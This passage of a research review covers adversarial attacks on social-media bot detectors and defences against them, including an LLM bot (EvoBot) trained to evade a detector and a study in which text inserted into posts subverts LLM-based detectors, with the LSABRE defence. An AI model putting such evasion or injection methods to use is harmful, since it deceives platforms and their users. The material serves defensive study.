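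*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, describes a later detector by Di Paolo and colleagues that turns digital DNA into images and classifies them with a neural network. The network learns from labelled sequences, so a defender could add evolved sequences to its training data. The review also reports very good results from Gilmary and colleagues, who measured the entropy of each sequence, or how varied and unpredictable it is. But the bots in the 2017 study had lower entropy than people, and an algorithm that makes bots behave more like people would probably remove much of that difference.

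### Criticism from the same researchers

In a 2021 overview, two years after the GenBot papers, Cresci and the same three colleagues assessed the early work on attacking bot detectors, including their own. They wrote that the simulated bots had been "tailored for testing specific detectors" and that this kind of work lacked broad applicability. Cresci had written in 2020 that the first efforts covered few cases and depended on the creativity of individual researchers.

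The criticism is justified because GenBot improves sequences of actions, which are what digital DNA detectors analyze. A bot that escapes such a detector may be easy for a different kind to catch. The REPLICANT experiments on Android malware give some reason to worry about training on such examples, because detectors trained on one narrow kind of attack remained vulnerable to a more varied one.

A tailored attack can still be useful, because defenders who rely on a particular detector need to know how someone could get past it. A bot operator who knew about digital DNA could run much the same search. The 2021 criticism is more damaging to the claim that a genetic algorithm can predict how bots in general will evolve. Cresci and colleagues saw more promise in neural networks that generate bots as training data.

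### Is a sequence of actions a realistic account?

Cresci's 2020 review lists as an open problem how to tell whether simulated bots are realistic and representative of future bots. Evolved sequences are more realistic than many altered malware features in one respect. An operator could carry out every sequence GenBot produces, because software can post tweets, replies and retweets in any order.

But a sequence leaves out most of what makes up an account. The letter A stands for a retweet but does not record whose post the bot retweeted. If the political bots' sequences contained more tweets and replies, the bots could still use their remaining retweets to support the candidate, or they could retweet strangers, which would not help him. The evolved sequence would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the account still serves the attacker's purpose, which a realistic attack example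 must do.

A bot with 90 retweets and little else could keep its purpose, but it would need about 90 tweets and 90 replies to reach the even mix that Cresci and colleagues found among people. Replies are the hardest to produce convincingly because they have to fit someone else's post. During the 2014 campaign in Rome, the political bots never answered anyone who wrote to them. Large language models have made replies much easier to write, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2019.

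The human accounts used as the target may be slightly unrepresentative too. The researchers found them by sending questions to random Twitter users and keeping those who answered. People who answer strangers probably reply more than most users. If so, bots evolved to resemble them would reply more than an ordinary account.

Timing could reveal bots whose sequences look human. The political bots all retweeted the candidate within minutes, and they could keep doing so after evolution had varied everything they did between those retweets. SynchroTrap, another detector from the 2010s, groups accounts that perform the same actions within the same period, so it could find this pattern, which digital DNA ignores.

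Researchers can add some of the missing information to the sequence. *Characterising Behavioural Families and Dynamics of Promotional Twitter Bots via Sequence-Based Modelling* (2025) replaces each letter with a block that also records links, images, repeated text, hashtags, emojis, sentiment and approximate timing. A genetic algorithm working on such blocks would have to disguise much more of the account. It would also face the problem of dependent features, since a post marked as repeated text, for instance, needs an earlier post to repeat.

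Followers and account age would still be missing. Cresci and colleagues compared the join dates and follower counts of whole groups and found that they were spread almost evenly over the possible range for people, but not for the newer bots. This comparison can show that a group contains bots, but not which accounts are bots. It would work equally well on evolved bots that kept their old accounts, because posting cannot change an account's join date.

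## Social bots generated by neural networks as training data

Cresci and colleagues preferred GANs to GenBot. These neural networks can generate an account's whole list of features, which can be used to train any detector. Most researchers who tried this were addressing the simpler problem that collections of labelled accounts often contain few bots, so a classifier has little to learn from.

### Making up for missing bots

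*CALEB* (Dialektakis, Dimitriadis and Vakali, 2022) describes two attempts by Bin Wu and colleagues to solve this problem. In 2019 they had 2,433 accounts, of which only about 440 (18%) were bots. They trained a GAN to generate more bots, added these to the data and trained a separate neural network on the expanded set. This worked better than five standard methods of oversampling, which means adding copies or close variants of rare examples. In 2020 they first sorted the bots into clusters of similar accounts, then used a conditional GAN, which generates examples of a requested category, to add more of the rare kinds of bot as well. The resulting detector had an F1 score of 0.976, again better than with standard oversampling.

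A GAN trained on bots works towards this objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the feature list of a real bot, $z$ is a list of random numbers, and $G(z)$ is the artificial bot that the generator makes from $z$. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a bot is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. In theory, this ends when the artificial bots have the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ is 0.5 for every bot.

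### More bots are not the same as harder bots

Data augmentation means adding artificial examples to make up for missing ones. It differs from defence against an attacker who adapts, although both add generated bots to the training data. The discriminator in Bin Wu's method separates real bots from generated ones, so a generated bot succeeds if it looks like a known bot. An operator trying to avoid detection needs bots that look like people.

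The invented bot from the beginning has a retweet share of 0.9 and a link share of 0.8. A GAN trained on many such bots would produce accounts with retweet shares of perhaps 0.85 or 0.95. Nothing in its training would lead it to produce the disguised version, with a retweet share of 0.3. Training on its output would give the detector more examples of the bots it already catches, and it would still miss the disguised bot.

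Dialektakis and colleagues say that in both of Bin Wu's papers, the generated bots are so similar to existing ones that the detectors remain vulnerable to bots that have changed. Two other groups tried to cover some of those changes by placing artificial examples where the data contained no known bots.

### Learning from benign users alone

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *One-Class Adversarial Nets for Fraud Detection*, used no malicious examples at all. Cresci and colleagues list this work under bot detection, but the tests were on Wikipedia vandals and credit card fraud. The system, OCAN, first compresses a user's history of edits into a list of 200 numbers, $v$. An ordinary GAN would then learn to imitate benign users. OCAN's generator aims for roughly the opposite distribution:

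$$p^*(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\tau\, p(v)} & \text{if } p(v) > \epsilon \\[2mm] C & \text{if } p(v) \le \epsilon \end{cases}$$

The value $p(v)$ describes how common benign users with the numbers $v$ are, $\epsilon$ is the threshold for "common", and $\tau$ and $C$ are constants. Where benign users are common, the generator should produce few examples, and fewer still as they become more common. Elsewhere it should spread its examples evenly. Another part of the training keeps the examples fairly close to real users, because a discriminator learns little from examples unlike any real user. The discriminator learns to separate benign users from generated examples, and OCAN treats any user classified with the generated examples as a vandal.

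Zheng and colleagues trained OCAN on 7,000 benign users and tested it on 3,000 other benign users and 3,000 vandals. Its F1 score was 0.901, compared with 0.833 for the best existing method of this kind and 0.870 for a version with an ordinary GAN. On the credit card data, OCAN scored 0.866 and the best existing method scored 0.858, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

Another test, in which the detectors had to classify users after each edit, shows how much labelling OCAN saves. OCAN scored 0.846. A conventional neural network scored 0.905 when trained on 1,000 labelled vandals and 0.795 when trained on 400, and it found no vandals when trained on 300. The conventional network would therefore probably need between 400 and 1,000 labelled vandals to match OCAN. OCAN did have some indirect help, since one of the four facts recorded about each edit was whether it would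 be reverted, and people or anti-vandalism software usually revert an edit because it looks bad.

The generated examples marked out a border around benign behaviour and were not predictions of what vandals would do. When Zheng and colleagues grouped similar users, 2,840 of 3,000 generated examples formed a group with no real users in it. The border is useful against vandals who behave unusually in any way, but a vandal who learns to edit like everyone else falls inside it.

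### Web bots with 1% of the labels

*Throwing Darts in the Dark?* (Jan, Hao and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to 23 million requests to three online services, all customers of the security company Radware. The bots in this study are not social media accounts but programs that visit websites, for example to copy data or click on advertisements. The detector classifies sequences of 30 requests from one internet address.

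Radware's own rules already caught the simple bots, so the researchers removed those and concentrated on bots that had failed a CAPTCHA. Labels are scarce because a website can't show CAPTCHAs to everyone without annoying its visitors. The method, ODDS, uses a GAN with two generators. One covers regions where behaviour is common and generates examples more conservatively the closer they are to benign users. The other fills the emptier regions more aggressively, since new kinds of bot may appear there.

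With 1% of the labels, ODDS performed nearly as well as existing methods trained on all of them. It also stayed effective longer as the bots changed over the following year.

Unusually, Jan and colleagues compare data augmentation directly with adversarial retraining. Their artificial bots made the detector harder to fool with attack examples, but only as a side effect, and combining the two methods helped it cope with a wider range of bots. This would be expected if the two methods cover different gaps. Augmentation fills empty regions, which protects against an operator whose changes happen to lead there, while adversarial retraining starts from changes that fool the detector. According to Dialektakis and colleagues, ODDS cannot recognise bots that behave like ordinary users and has trouble with people who behave very differently from most others.

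### CALEB: testing on bots that came later

Dialektakis and colleagues wanted their GANs to simulate how bots evolve. Their data consisted of 69,171 Twitter accounts from 24 collections, with 310 features per account. The number of bots of each type ranged from 497 political bots to 17,071 spam bots.

They first used a conditional GAN to make up for the shortage of some types of account, adding two artificial accounts for every real one. The shortage had hardly been a problem, so the additions made little difference. The F1 score of a random forest rose from 0.876 to 0.879, and its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.9%.

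The researchers next added artificial bots to the test data. A random forest trained only on real accounts did badly, with an F1 score below 0.5, but training on artificial bots from the GAN that generated the test bots restored its performance. This is weak evidence because it shows only that a classifier can learn to recognise the output of a particular GAN. They conceded they could not be sure their artificial bots resembled real future bots.

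They therefore trained a random forest on a collection from 2011 and tested it on three newer ones, two from 2017 (Gilani and Varol) and one from 2018 (Cresci-Stock). The GAN in this test was an AC-GAN, whose discriminator also learns to predict an account's type. They compared it with ADASYN, a standard oversampling method that blends similar examples. The table gives F1 scores.

| Newer accounts | Trained on 2011 data | With ADASYN | With AC-GAN |
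|---|---|---|---|
| Gilani | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.556 |
| Varol | 0.761 | 0.744 | 0.782 |
| Cresci-Stock | 0.569 | 0.594 | 0.628 |

The GAN raised the score every time, though only by about 0.02 on the two collections from 2017. The "up to 10%" in the paper's abstract is the relative gain on Cresci-Stock, where the score rose by 0.059, but ADASYN alone raised it by 0.025. Dialektakis and colleagues give no margins of error. Still, this is a much better test than the one with artificial bots, because real operators made the newer accounts.

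They attribute the gain to variety. ADASYN's accounts had almost the same distribution as the originals, while the AC-GAN's differed more. In theory, a GAN's output should match the distribution of its training data, so the useful variety seems to have arisen because the AC-GAN imitated the data imperfectly. Nothing steered the AC-GAN towards changes a bot operator would make or checked that a real account could have the combinations of features it generated.

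### How EvoBot and its detector train each other

A generator needs feedback from the bot detector itself to make its bots harder to detect. *Adversarial Botometer* (Najari and Rafiei, 2024) set a conversational bot against a text-based detector in a simulated game, and also tested the detector on data that contained the bot's attack examples. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained both the bot and the detector over several rounds, as RADAR does for altered facts. Its main aim was to build realistic artificial users for social simulations, and the improved detector was a by-product.

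Their bot, EvoBot, is a version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The data came from 12 communities in TwiBot-22, a large collection of Twitter accounts. These communities contained about 40,000 accounts, 13% of them bots. EvoBot first learned to write like the human users. Four rounds followed, each with these steps:

1. The program draws 1,024 bot accounts at random, and EvoBot writes two sets of posts for each. Its instructions include summaries of the account and of the accounts connected to it.
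2. The detector estimates how likely the account is to be human with each set of posts. It also uses the account's profile data and its network of followers, which stay the same.
3. The program trains EvoBot to prefer the set with the higher estimate.
4. The program replaces the posts of every bot in the data with posts by the previous version of EvoBot, and trains a new classifier on the result. From then on, the detector's estimate is a weighted average of this classifier and all the earlier ones.

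The third step uses direct preference optimisation, which needs only pairs of better and worse answers. If $y_w$ is the preferred set of posts and $y_l$ the other one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that EvoBot writes these posts before and after the adjustment, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ was 0.2. Before any adjustment, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If EvoBot becomes twice as likely to write the preferred posts and half as likely to write the others, the loss falls to 0.56.

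The preference is only relative. If the detector gives one set a 10% chance of being human and the other 5%, EvoBot still learns from the first, although the detector would flag both. EvoBot can therefore improve in small steps long before it fools the detector.

### What the detector gained

As the rounds went on, the detector's F1 score against the current version of EvoBot fell from 0.851 to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550. This looks like a defeat for the detector, but the attacker was improving at the same time. A fairer comparison keeps the bots the same and changes only the detector:

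| Bots in the test | F1 score, original detector | F1 score, hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original bots in the 12 communities | 0.424 | 0.561 |
| Final version of EvoBot | 0.393 | 0.550 |
| Cresci-15, an older collection | 0.148 | 0.285 |
| TwiBot-20, an older collection | 0.237 | 0.343 |

Hardening helped in all four tests, including against the final EvoBot, whose posts the detector had not seen in training. The original detector scored 0.851 against the first EvoBot but only 0.424 on real bots, so EvoBot's early posts were much easier to recognise than those of real bots. By the end, they were about as hard to recognise.

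The hardened detector still does not perform well on unfamiliar collections. On the 12 communities, its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but flagging no accounts would have given about 85%. On Cresci-15, it classified 43.7% of accounts correctly, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Hardening improved performance on these collections but did not make up for their differences from the training data, which may include differences in how people labelled the accounts.

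Kong and colleagues regard the levelling off at 0.55 as a sign that the training was converging. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, it ends when EvoBot writes exactly as people do. If $\pi_H$ is the probability that a person writes a given post and $\pi_E$ the probability that EvoBot does, the best possible detector gives that post a probability of being human of

$$F^* = \frac{\pi_H}{\pi_H + \pi_E}$$

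When the two probabilities are equal, this is always one half. The proof thus describes complete success for the bot. It doesn't guarantee any benefit to the detector, which could no longer learn anything from the text and would have to rely on the profile and the network, since EvoBot doesn't change those. Four rounds with 1,024 pairs each are also too few to tell whether the bot and the detector had settled.

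### Why the average beat the latest classifier

On the original data, the average of all the classifiers scored 0.561, while the latest one alone scored 0.457. Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to data augmentation. Each version of EvoBot writes differently, so a detector that draws on all the rounds has learned from more posts and a wider variety of them.

Another possible reason is that only the original classifier had learned from what the real bots wrote. By the last round, EvoBot's posts had replaced those of all the real bots. Suppose the five classifiers, from oldest to newest, give a real bot a 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70% chance of being human. The newest alone would classify it as human, but the average is 44%, so the detector flags it as a bot.

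Two intermediate versions fit this explanation. One gave the newest classifier about 43% of the total weight and the original about 6%, and scored 0.526. The other gave them about 24% and 16%, and scored 0.550. The more weight the older classifiers had, the better the detector did on the original bots. A detector retrained only on the latest attacks may become worse at catching older ones, which operators may still be using. Dalvi and colleagues' filter had a similar problem when spammers returned to words they had dropped.

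### What EvoBot's posts leave out

Kong and colleagues asked five people to classify 300 individual posts. The participants judged 62.0% of the final EvoBot's posts to be human, compared with 48.1% of posts by an ordinary Llama 2 and 72.7% of posts written by people. The hardened detector did no better on EvoBot's posts, catching 35.3% of them, while the participants caught 38.0%.

But a bot operator has to do more than make posts sound human. The instructions let EvoBot write about any topic, and the researchers had removed links from the human posts it learned from. One of the original accounts posted short headlines about medical research, such as the discovery of a genetic cause for an allergy to vibration. EvoBot's final version replaced them with a long, chatty paragraph about probiotics and pregnancy. If the headlines were meant to bring readers to a website, the new post no longer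 serves that purpose.

EvoBot's posts are therefore realistic as text but not necessarily as attack examples. A spam bot that has to mention its product in every post would have less freedom and probably be easier to catch. The detector may have trained on posts that were harder to recognize by style than those of real bots, but less constrained in content.

### Imitations of real users

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, focused on making the training examples realistic. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, and had language models write a replacement for each one. The model received the discussion and a description of the user based on earlier conversations. In half of the set-ups, it also received the five most similar discussions the user had taken part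 in. It had to match the length of the original message, and the researchers removed giveaways such as long dashes from its output. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages.

The best detector trained on these pairs reached a ROC-AUC of 96.9% on messages from users it had not seen in training. Existing detectors reached between 60 and 70%. ROC-AUC was lower for messages of up to 50 characters (92.0%) than for those of more than 150 (99.0%).

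Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter bots run with language models, was a harder test. ROC-AUC fell to about 72% for single messages. But platforms usually need to identify accounts, and averaging the scores of an account's messages raised the best result to 98.9%. Twenty messages per account were enough for about 97%. By a rough calculation, averaging 20 messages would raise a ROC-AUC of 72% to more than 99% if the errors on different messages were independent and the scores followed bell curves. The real figure is lower, probably because the detector tends to make similar errors on messages from the same account. An operator could avoid this kind of detection by posting only once or twice from each account.

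How the training examples were made mattered a great deal. A detector trained on MultiSocial, a collection in which language models had mostly reworded existing posts, scored 97.4% on that collection but 58.2% on single messages from Fox8-23. The collections differ in other ways too, but the result fits the earlier finding that attack examples protect best when they resemble real attacks.

Trokhymovych and colleagues call their method adversarial because it imitates a malicious operator. The language models received no feedback from any detector, though, so this report counts the method as data augmentation with unusually realistic examples. The method depends on real operators using similar models and instructions. Output from the larger of the two language models was already harder to detect, with a ROC-AUC of 96.1% against 97.8% for the smaller one, and the researchers expect defenders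 to have to keep retraining on the output of new models.

They also warn that Fox8-23 makes their detector look better than it is. The dataset's creators found the bots through messages that revealed they were bots, and collected them before language models wrote as well as they do now.

### Attacks on detectors that are themselves language models

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the detector if it is given an account's profile and posts and asked whether a bot runs the account. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) tested three such models on 1,000 bots and 1,000 people from TwiBot-20. Llama 3 was 90.8% accurate and Gemma 89.3%. Mistral classified nearly every account as human and was 52.0% accurate.

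One group of attacks rewrote a bot's posts to make them seem more legitimate, which lowered Llama's accuracy by around 10 percentage points and Gemma's by around 35. The other group added text to the posts meant to interfere with the language model. These attacks lowered the models' accuracy by up to 48 points, which left both below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. This weakness is new with detectors built on language models, because an ordinary classifier of account statistics has no instructions that added text could interfere with.

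Their defence, LSABRE, combines several language models with different instructions. Some check the posts for signs of tampering. If they find any, others classify the account with added warnings about manipulation. The figures without the defence are averages for Llama and Gemma.

| | Accuracy | Bots found | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
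| Attack, no defence | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| Attack, with LSABRE | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

LSABRE recovered most of the performance lost to the attacks, but the test contained equal numbers of bots and people. At the same rates, among 1,000 accounts with 100 bots, it would find 86 bots and wrongly flag 117 people.

The result is probably also somewhat optimistic, because Orenstein and Birman chose the ensemble's members for their performance against these same attacks and tested defences against only the simplest kind of rewriting. When they repeated the basic test, without any attack, about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen by 6 points and Gemma's by 10, possibly because of updates to the models. Given changes of that size, the remaining 4-point gap between 86% and 90% means little.

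LSABRE includes examples of rewritten posts and inserted text in some of its instructions, but it does not train the models on the attacks. Orenstein and Birman left out adversarial training because they assumed that the defender cannot access the model's internals. This is true for a company that pays to use somebody else's model over the internet, but the three models in the study are free to download and retrain. Orenstein and Birman have also published their rewritten accounts, so a defender could add them to the training data and test whether that works better than warnings.

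## Fake-account detection inside social media companies

Researchers usually test bot detectors on accounts collected years earlier, but social media companies face operators who can change their accounts as soon as they start losing them. Facebook has described two of its detectors in detail. TIES uses the sequence of an account's actions, and outside researchers have attacked a version of it with generated posts. Deep Entity Classification relies on facts about an account's neighbours, which the account's operator can hardly change.

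### TIES: actions, targets and timing

Like digital DNA, the model that Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020), in *TIES*, describe treats an account's history as a sequence. Digital DNA has three letters, while TIES distinguishes 44 kinds of action, such as liking a post, following a page or sending a message. When account $u$ takes action $a_t$ towards a target $v_t$, the model represents this step as one long list of numbers:

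$$x_t = [\,e(u),\; e(a_t),\; e(v_t),\; \Delta_t\,]$$

The numbers $e(a_t)$ represent the kind of action, and the model learns them during training. The numbers $e(u)$ and $e(v_t)$ describe the positions of the account and its target in Facebook's network of friendships, group memberships and other lasting connections. $\Delta_t$ is the time between actions. A neural network takes the whole sequence as input and estimates how likely the account is to be fake. TIES can therefore use targets and timing, which GenBot's evolved sequences did not include.

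Facebook already had a classifier with more than 1,000 hand-made features. TIES alone did worse than this classifier in tests on data from 2.5 million accounts, a fifth of them fake. Combining the two scores raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of TIES that ignored the order of the actions added half as much. At Facebook's size, even a small gain means catching many more fake accounts. Noorshams and colleagues report no tests against an attacker.

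### PETGEN: one more post

*PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) generates a malicious user's next post to fool a detector that classifies users by their sequence of posts. It adds the new post at the end and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The user is still malicious, so the "malicious" label stays correct.

PETGEN first learns to write a user's next post on a given topic, paying most attention to the user's earlier posts on similar topics. Further training then minimises the sum of four losses:

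$$L = L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{attack}} + L_{\text{topic}} + L_{\text{recent}}$$

The total falls when the post sounds more like the user, pushes the detector towards the wrong classification, stays on topic and fits the user's last few posts. MALCOM, the program that writes comments under news stories, did not have to imitate a particular person.

The data covered 3,940 Yelp reviewers, about half of whom Yelp's software had identified as fraudulent, and 794 Wikipedia editors, half of them vandals. Bing He and colleagues attacked two neural networks that read a user's posts in order, HRNN and the sequence-reading part of TIES. The table compares PETGEN with repeating one of the user's old posts on a similar topic.

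| Data | Detector | F1 score, no attack | After repeating an old post | After PETGEN | PETGEN's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TIES (part) | 0.686 | 0.625 | 0.501 | 35.8% |
| | HRNN | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.550 | 21.2% |
| Wikipedia | TIES (part) | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.478 | 24.0% |
| | HRNN | 0.601 | 0.550 | 0.474 | 27.0% |

PETGEN did the most damage in every case, but on Wikipedia, repeating an old edit did three quarters as much damage to TIES. PETGEN still lowered the F1 scores to between 0.511 and 0.578 when it could train only against a substitute detector.

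These detectors were weak even before the attack. Flagging every user would give an F1 score of about 0.66 on the Yelp data and 0.67 on the Wikipedia data, higher than three of the four detectors scored without any attack. The attack's success rate also counts cases where the new post made an honest user look malicious, which don't help an operator trying to escape detection. Only 70.8% of the generated Yelp reviews had the same sentiment as the review they replaced, and a negative review is useless to a fraudster whom a restaurant pays for praise.

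The experiment doesn't support the claim by Cresci and colleagues that such posts would allow malicious users to escape Facebook's detector. It used no Facebook data, and the version of TIES it attacked read the text of posts but had no information about the network of connections. That version also worked alone, whereas Facebook got its best results by combining TIES with the older classifier. In the PETGEN study, He and colleagues left defences to future work, so it doesn't show whether training on PETGEN's posts would have helped.

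### Deep Entity Classification: judging an account by its neighbours

The operator of a fake account controls how many friend requests it sends, but not how many its friends send. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (*Deep Entity Classification*, 2021) built Facebook's other detector (DEC) on this difference. They use the term "direct feature" for a fact about the account itself, and "deep feature" for a summary of facts about the things connected to it. The average age of the friends' accounts, for example, is a deep feature.

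DEC uses only deep features. It starts from an account and collects facts about the friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses connected to it, then about their connections. It summarises these facts with statistics such as averages, percentiles and counts, which gives more than 20,000 features per account. To save computing time, it randomly samples at most 50 neighbours for each feature, and it draws a new sample whenever it classifies the account again.

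Xu and colleagues left out direct features partly because an experimental spam detector had learned to rely on whether a user posted links. It flagged almost everyone who posted them, and a spammer could evade it by putting the web address in a picture.

The operator of a fake account can post fewer links with almost no effort, but raising the average age of its friends' accounts is much harder. Suppose a fake account has 200 friends, of which 160 are other fakes registered this month and 40 are real people whose accounts are eight years old on average. The average age of all 200 accounts is about 1.6 years. To raise it to four years, the operator needs 120 more friends like the 40 real ones. If one stranger in ten accepts, that takes 1,200 friend requests, and other detectors can use the 1,080 failed requests as a warning sign.

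In *SocialWatch*, Huang, Xie and colleagues had already chosen features of the social graph because these were hard to mimic.

### Noisy labels first, clean labels second

A detector with 20,000 features needs far more labelled accounts than human reviewers can supply. DEC's training therefore has two stages:

1. A neural network learns from more than 30 million accounts with approximate labels for abuse, and about 260 million presumed to be benign. The abuse labels come from user reports, simple rules (against sending friend requests too quickly, for instance) and waves of attacks that Facebook had discovered. The network learns to recognise fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts at the same time, and in doing so condenses the features into 32 numbers.
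2. A small set of decision trees learns from these 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that reviewers labelled by hand.

Reviewers checked a sample of the approximate labels and found 90 to 95% correct. That is accurate enough for learning which features matter, and the hand-labelled accounts then set the boundary between abusive and benign accounts.

Xu and colleagues tested DEC on 60,000 accounts, half of them abusive, that had already passed Facebook's early checks. A conventional model of the accounts' own behaviour had a ROC-AUC of 81%, compared with 89% for DEC's first stage alone and 90% for both stages. The second stage helped more when the threshold was strict enough that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive. At that precision, DEC found 50% of the abusive accounts with both stages and 22% with only the first. The conventional model could not reach that precision at any threshold.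 However, it had learned from much less data, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

### The effect on abusive accounts

Facebook's reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users every day for a month and found that an average of 3.8% were abusive. Adding the accounts that only DEC had caught raises the figure to 5.2%, so Xu and colleagues conclude that DEC reduced abusive accounts by 27%. VentureBeat (2019) reported an earlier estimate of 20%.

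The 5.2% is a calculation, since Facebook did not switch DEC off to measure the effect. It may be too high if operators replaced the accounts they lost, because the total would then include replacements they would not otherwise have created.

Before DEC, Facebook had seen operators adapt to new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues had no reports of such adaptation in the more than two years after DEC was introduced. During the month of measurements, at least 97% of the accounts it flagged were abusive. This is rare evidence of a detector remaining effective against real attackers, but it does not show how DEC would perform against the strongest possible attacks, because nobody searched for its weak points as He and colleagues did for TIES.

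### Costly features or attack examples?

Training on attack examples helps a detector handle the changes an attacker can make, while choosing features that are hard to change leaves the attacker with fewer options. With such features, the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker will try next. This avoids a weakness in several of the other cases, where training on one attack left a detector open to another. The defender also doesn't have to produce realistic attack examples, which for accounts would mean inventing friends, groups and devices as well as posts.

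But connections can become easier for attackers to get. The political bots in Rome had thousands of followers, and language models now help attackers win over strangers. A hijacked account already has a real person's friends, and Xu and colleagues do not report separately how well DEC detects such accounts. They acknowledge that DEC has little information to use when an account has few connections. Judging people by their neighbours can also harm innocent users, since an attacker could surround a victim with fake friends. Xu and colleagues think this would be difficult because the victim would have to accept many requests. People whose accounts DEC flags can also ask for a human review.

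The two approaches can be combined when attackers can still easily make some changes that help them avoid detection. A platform could add simulated fake accounts and friend requests to a copy of its social graph, recalculate the features and train on the result. Altering the 20,000 features directly would be quicker, but many of the resulting combinations could not occur on a real network, and training on impossible examples of this kind barely helped malware detectors. Attack examples would probably be most useful at sign-up, where Facebook uses simpler models, because a new account has hardly any neighbours and its operator chooses most of the information available to the detector.

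DEC learns from real attacks, and about a tenth of its approximate labels for abuse came from waves of attacks that Facebook had discovered. No public evidence shows whether Meta, Facebook's parent company, or any other large platform trains its fake-account detectors on generated attacks. The papers on TIES and DEC do not mention the practice. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announce more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules but do not explain how the company trains them. Companies have good reason to hide their defences from attackers, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

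### Poisoned training data

A detector can still learn from corrupted labels even if its features are hard for attackers to manipulate. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Fake Twitter Account Detection* (2020), Kantartopoulos, Pitropakis and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University poisoned the training data of a detector built on AdaBoost, which combines many very small decision trees. The data were about three million tweets from the 2016 US election, and the detector used simple facts such as language, region and number of followers.

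The assumed attacker can edit the training data. One attack changed the labels of randomly chosen fake accounts to "legitimate". The other added altered copies of existing records, labelled as legitimate. The countermeasure compares each record with its five nearest neighbours, the records with the most similar features. If at least four neighbours share a label that differs from the record's, the program marks the record as suspicious. It then uses the number of suspicious records to decide how many labels to change back.

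| Attack | Share of records poisoned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after poisoning | Accuracy after the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | 7% | 81% | 48% | 81% |
| Added records | 5% | 81% | 38% | 88% |
| Changed labels, data in 12 batches | 5% on average | 83% | 44% | 71% |
| Added records, data in 12 batches | 10% on average | 83% | 67% | 77% |

The countermeasure worked well when all the data was available at once. It was unreliable when the data arrived in batches and Kantartopoulos and colleagues trained a separate detector on each. When the attack added records, the detector was less accurate after the countermeasure than before it in four of the twelve batches. In one of these, poisoning cut accuracy from 98% to 47%, and the countermeasure lowered it further to 30%. An attacker could also add groups of similar records with the same wrong label, which would outvote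 their correctly labelled neighbours.

In the first batch, changing 1% of the labels cut the Twitter detector's accuracy from 78% to 19%. But DEC worked well even though 5 to 10% of its approximate labels for abuse were wrong. The Twitter detector seems to have been unusually fragile, so its figures are a poor guide to how poisoning would affect other detectors.

Poisoning DEC would also take far more effort. Anyone can report a user, but these reports affect only the approximate labels. To corrupt 7% of the hand-made labels, an attacker would have to deceive reviewers about 16,800 accounts, and Facebook picks the accounts for review at random.

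### What platforms' figures can and cannot show

Meta (2026) reports that it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and about 5% in the fourth. In a submission to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta gave quarterly figures ranging from 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and stopped the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts.

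A higher count of removed fake accounts can mean that detection improved or that operators created more accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes variation in the count to unpredictable attackers, and excludes attempts that the company blocks at sign-up. If Meta became better at blocking those attempts, its removal count would fall. Most of the accounts it counts are also easy to detect. According to slides on DEC by Xu and colleagues, the company removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration.

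Meta also reports that, of the fake accounts it removed in late 2025, its systems found 99.9% before any user reported them. This rate excludes fake accounts that nobody found. If a platform finds 999 fake accounts itself, learns of one more from a user and misses 500, the rate is still 99.9%, although a third of the fake accounts remain.

The estimated share of fake accounts is more informative, because it covers accounts that the detectors missed. But it rose between the third and fourth quarters of 2025 while removals rose by 59%, so the two figures don't show whether the detectors improved. Meta also counts a personal profile for a pet or a business as fake, so the estimate includes harmless accounts as well as malicious ones. If Meta still relies on reviewers for this estimate, as Facebook did when it measured DEC, the estimate will miss fake accounts that also fool people, as most of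 the newer Twitter bots did.

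## Why so few detectors are trained on attack examples

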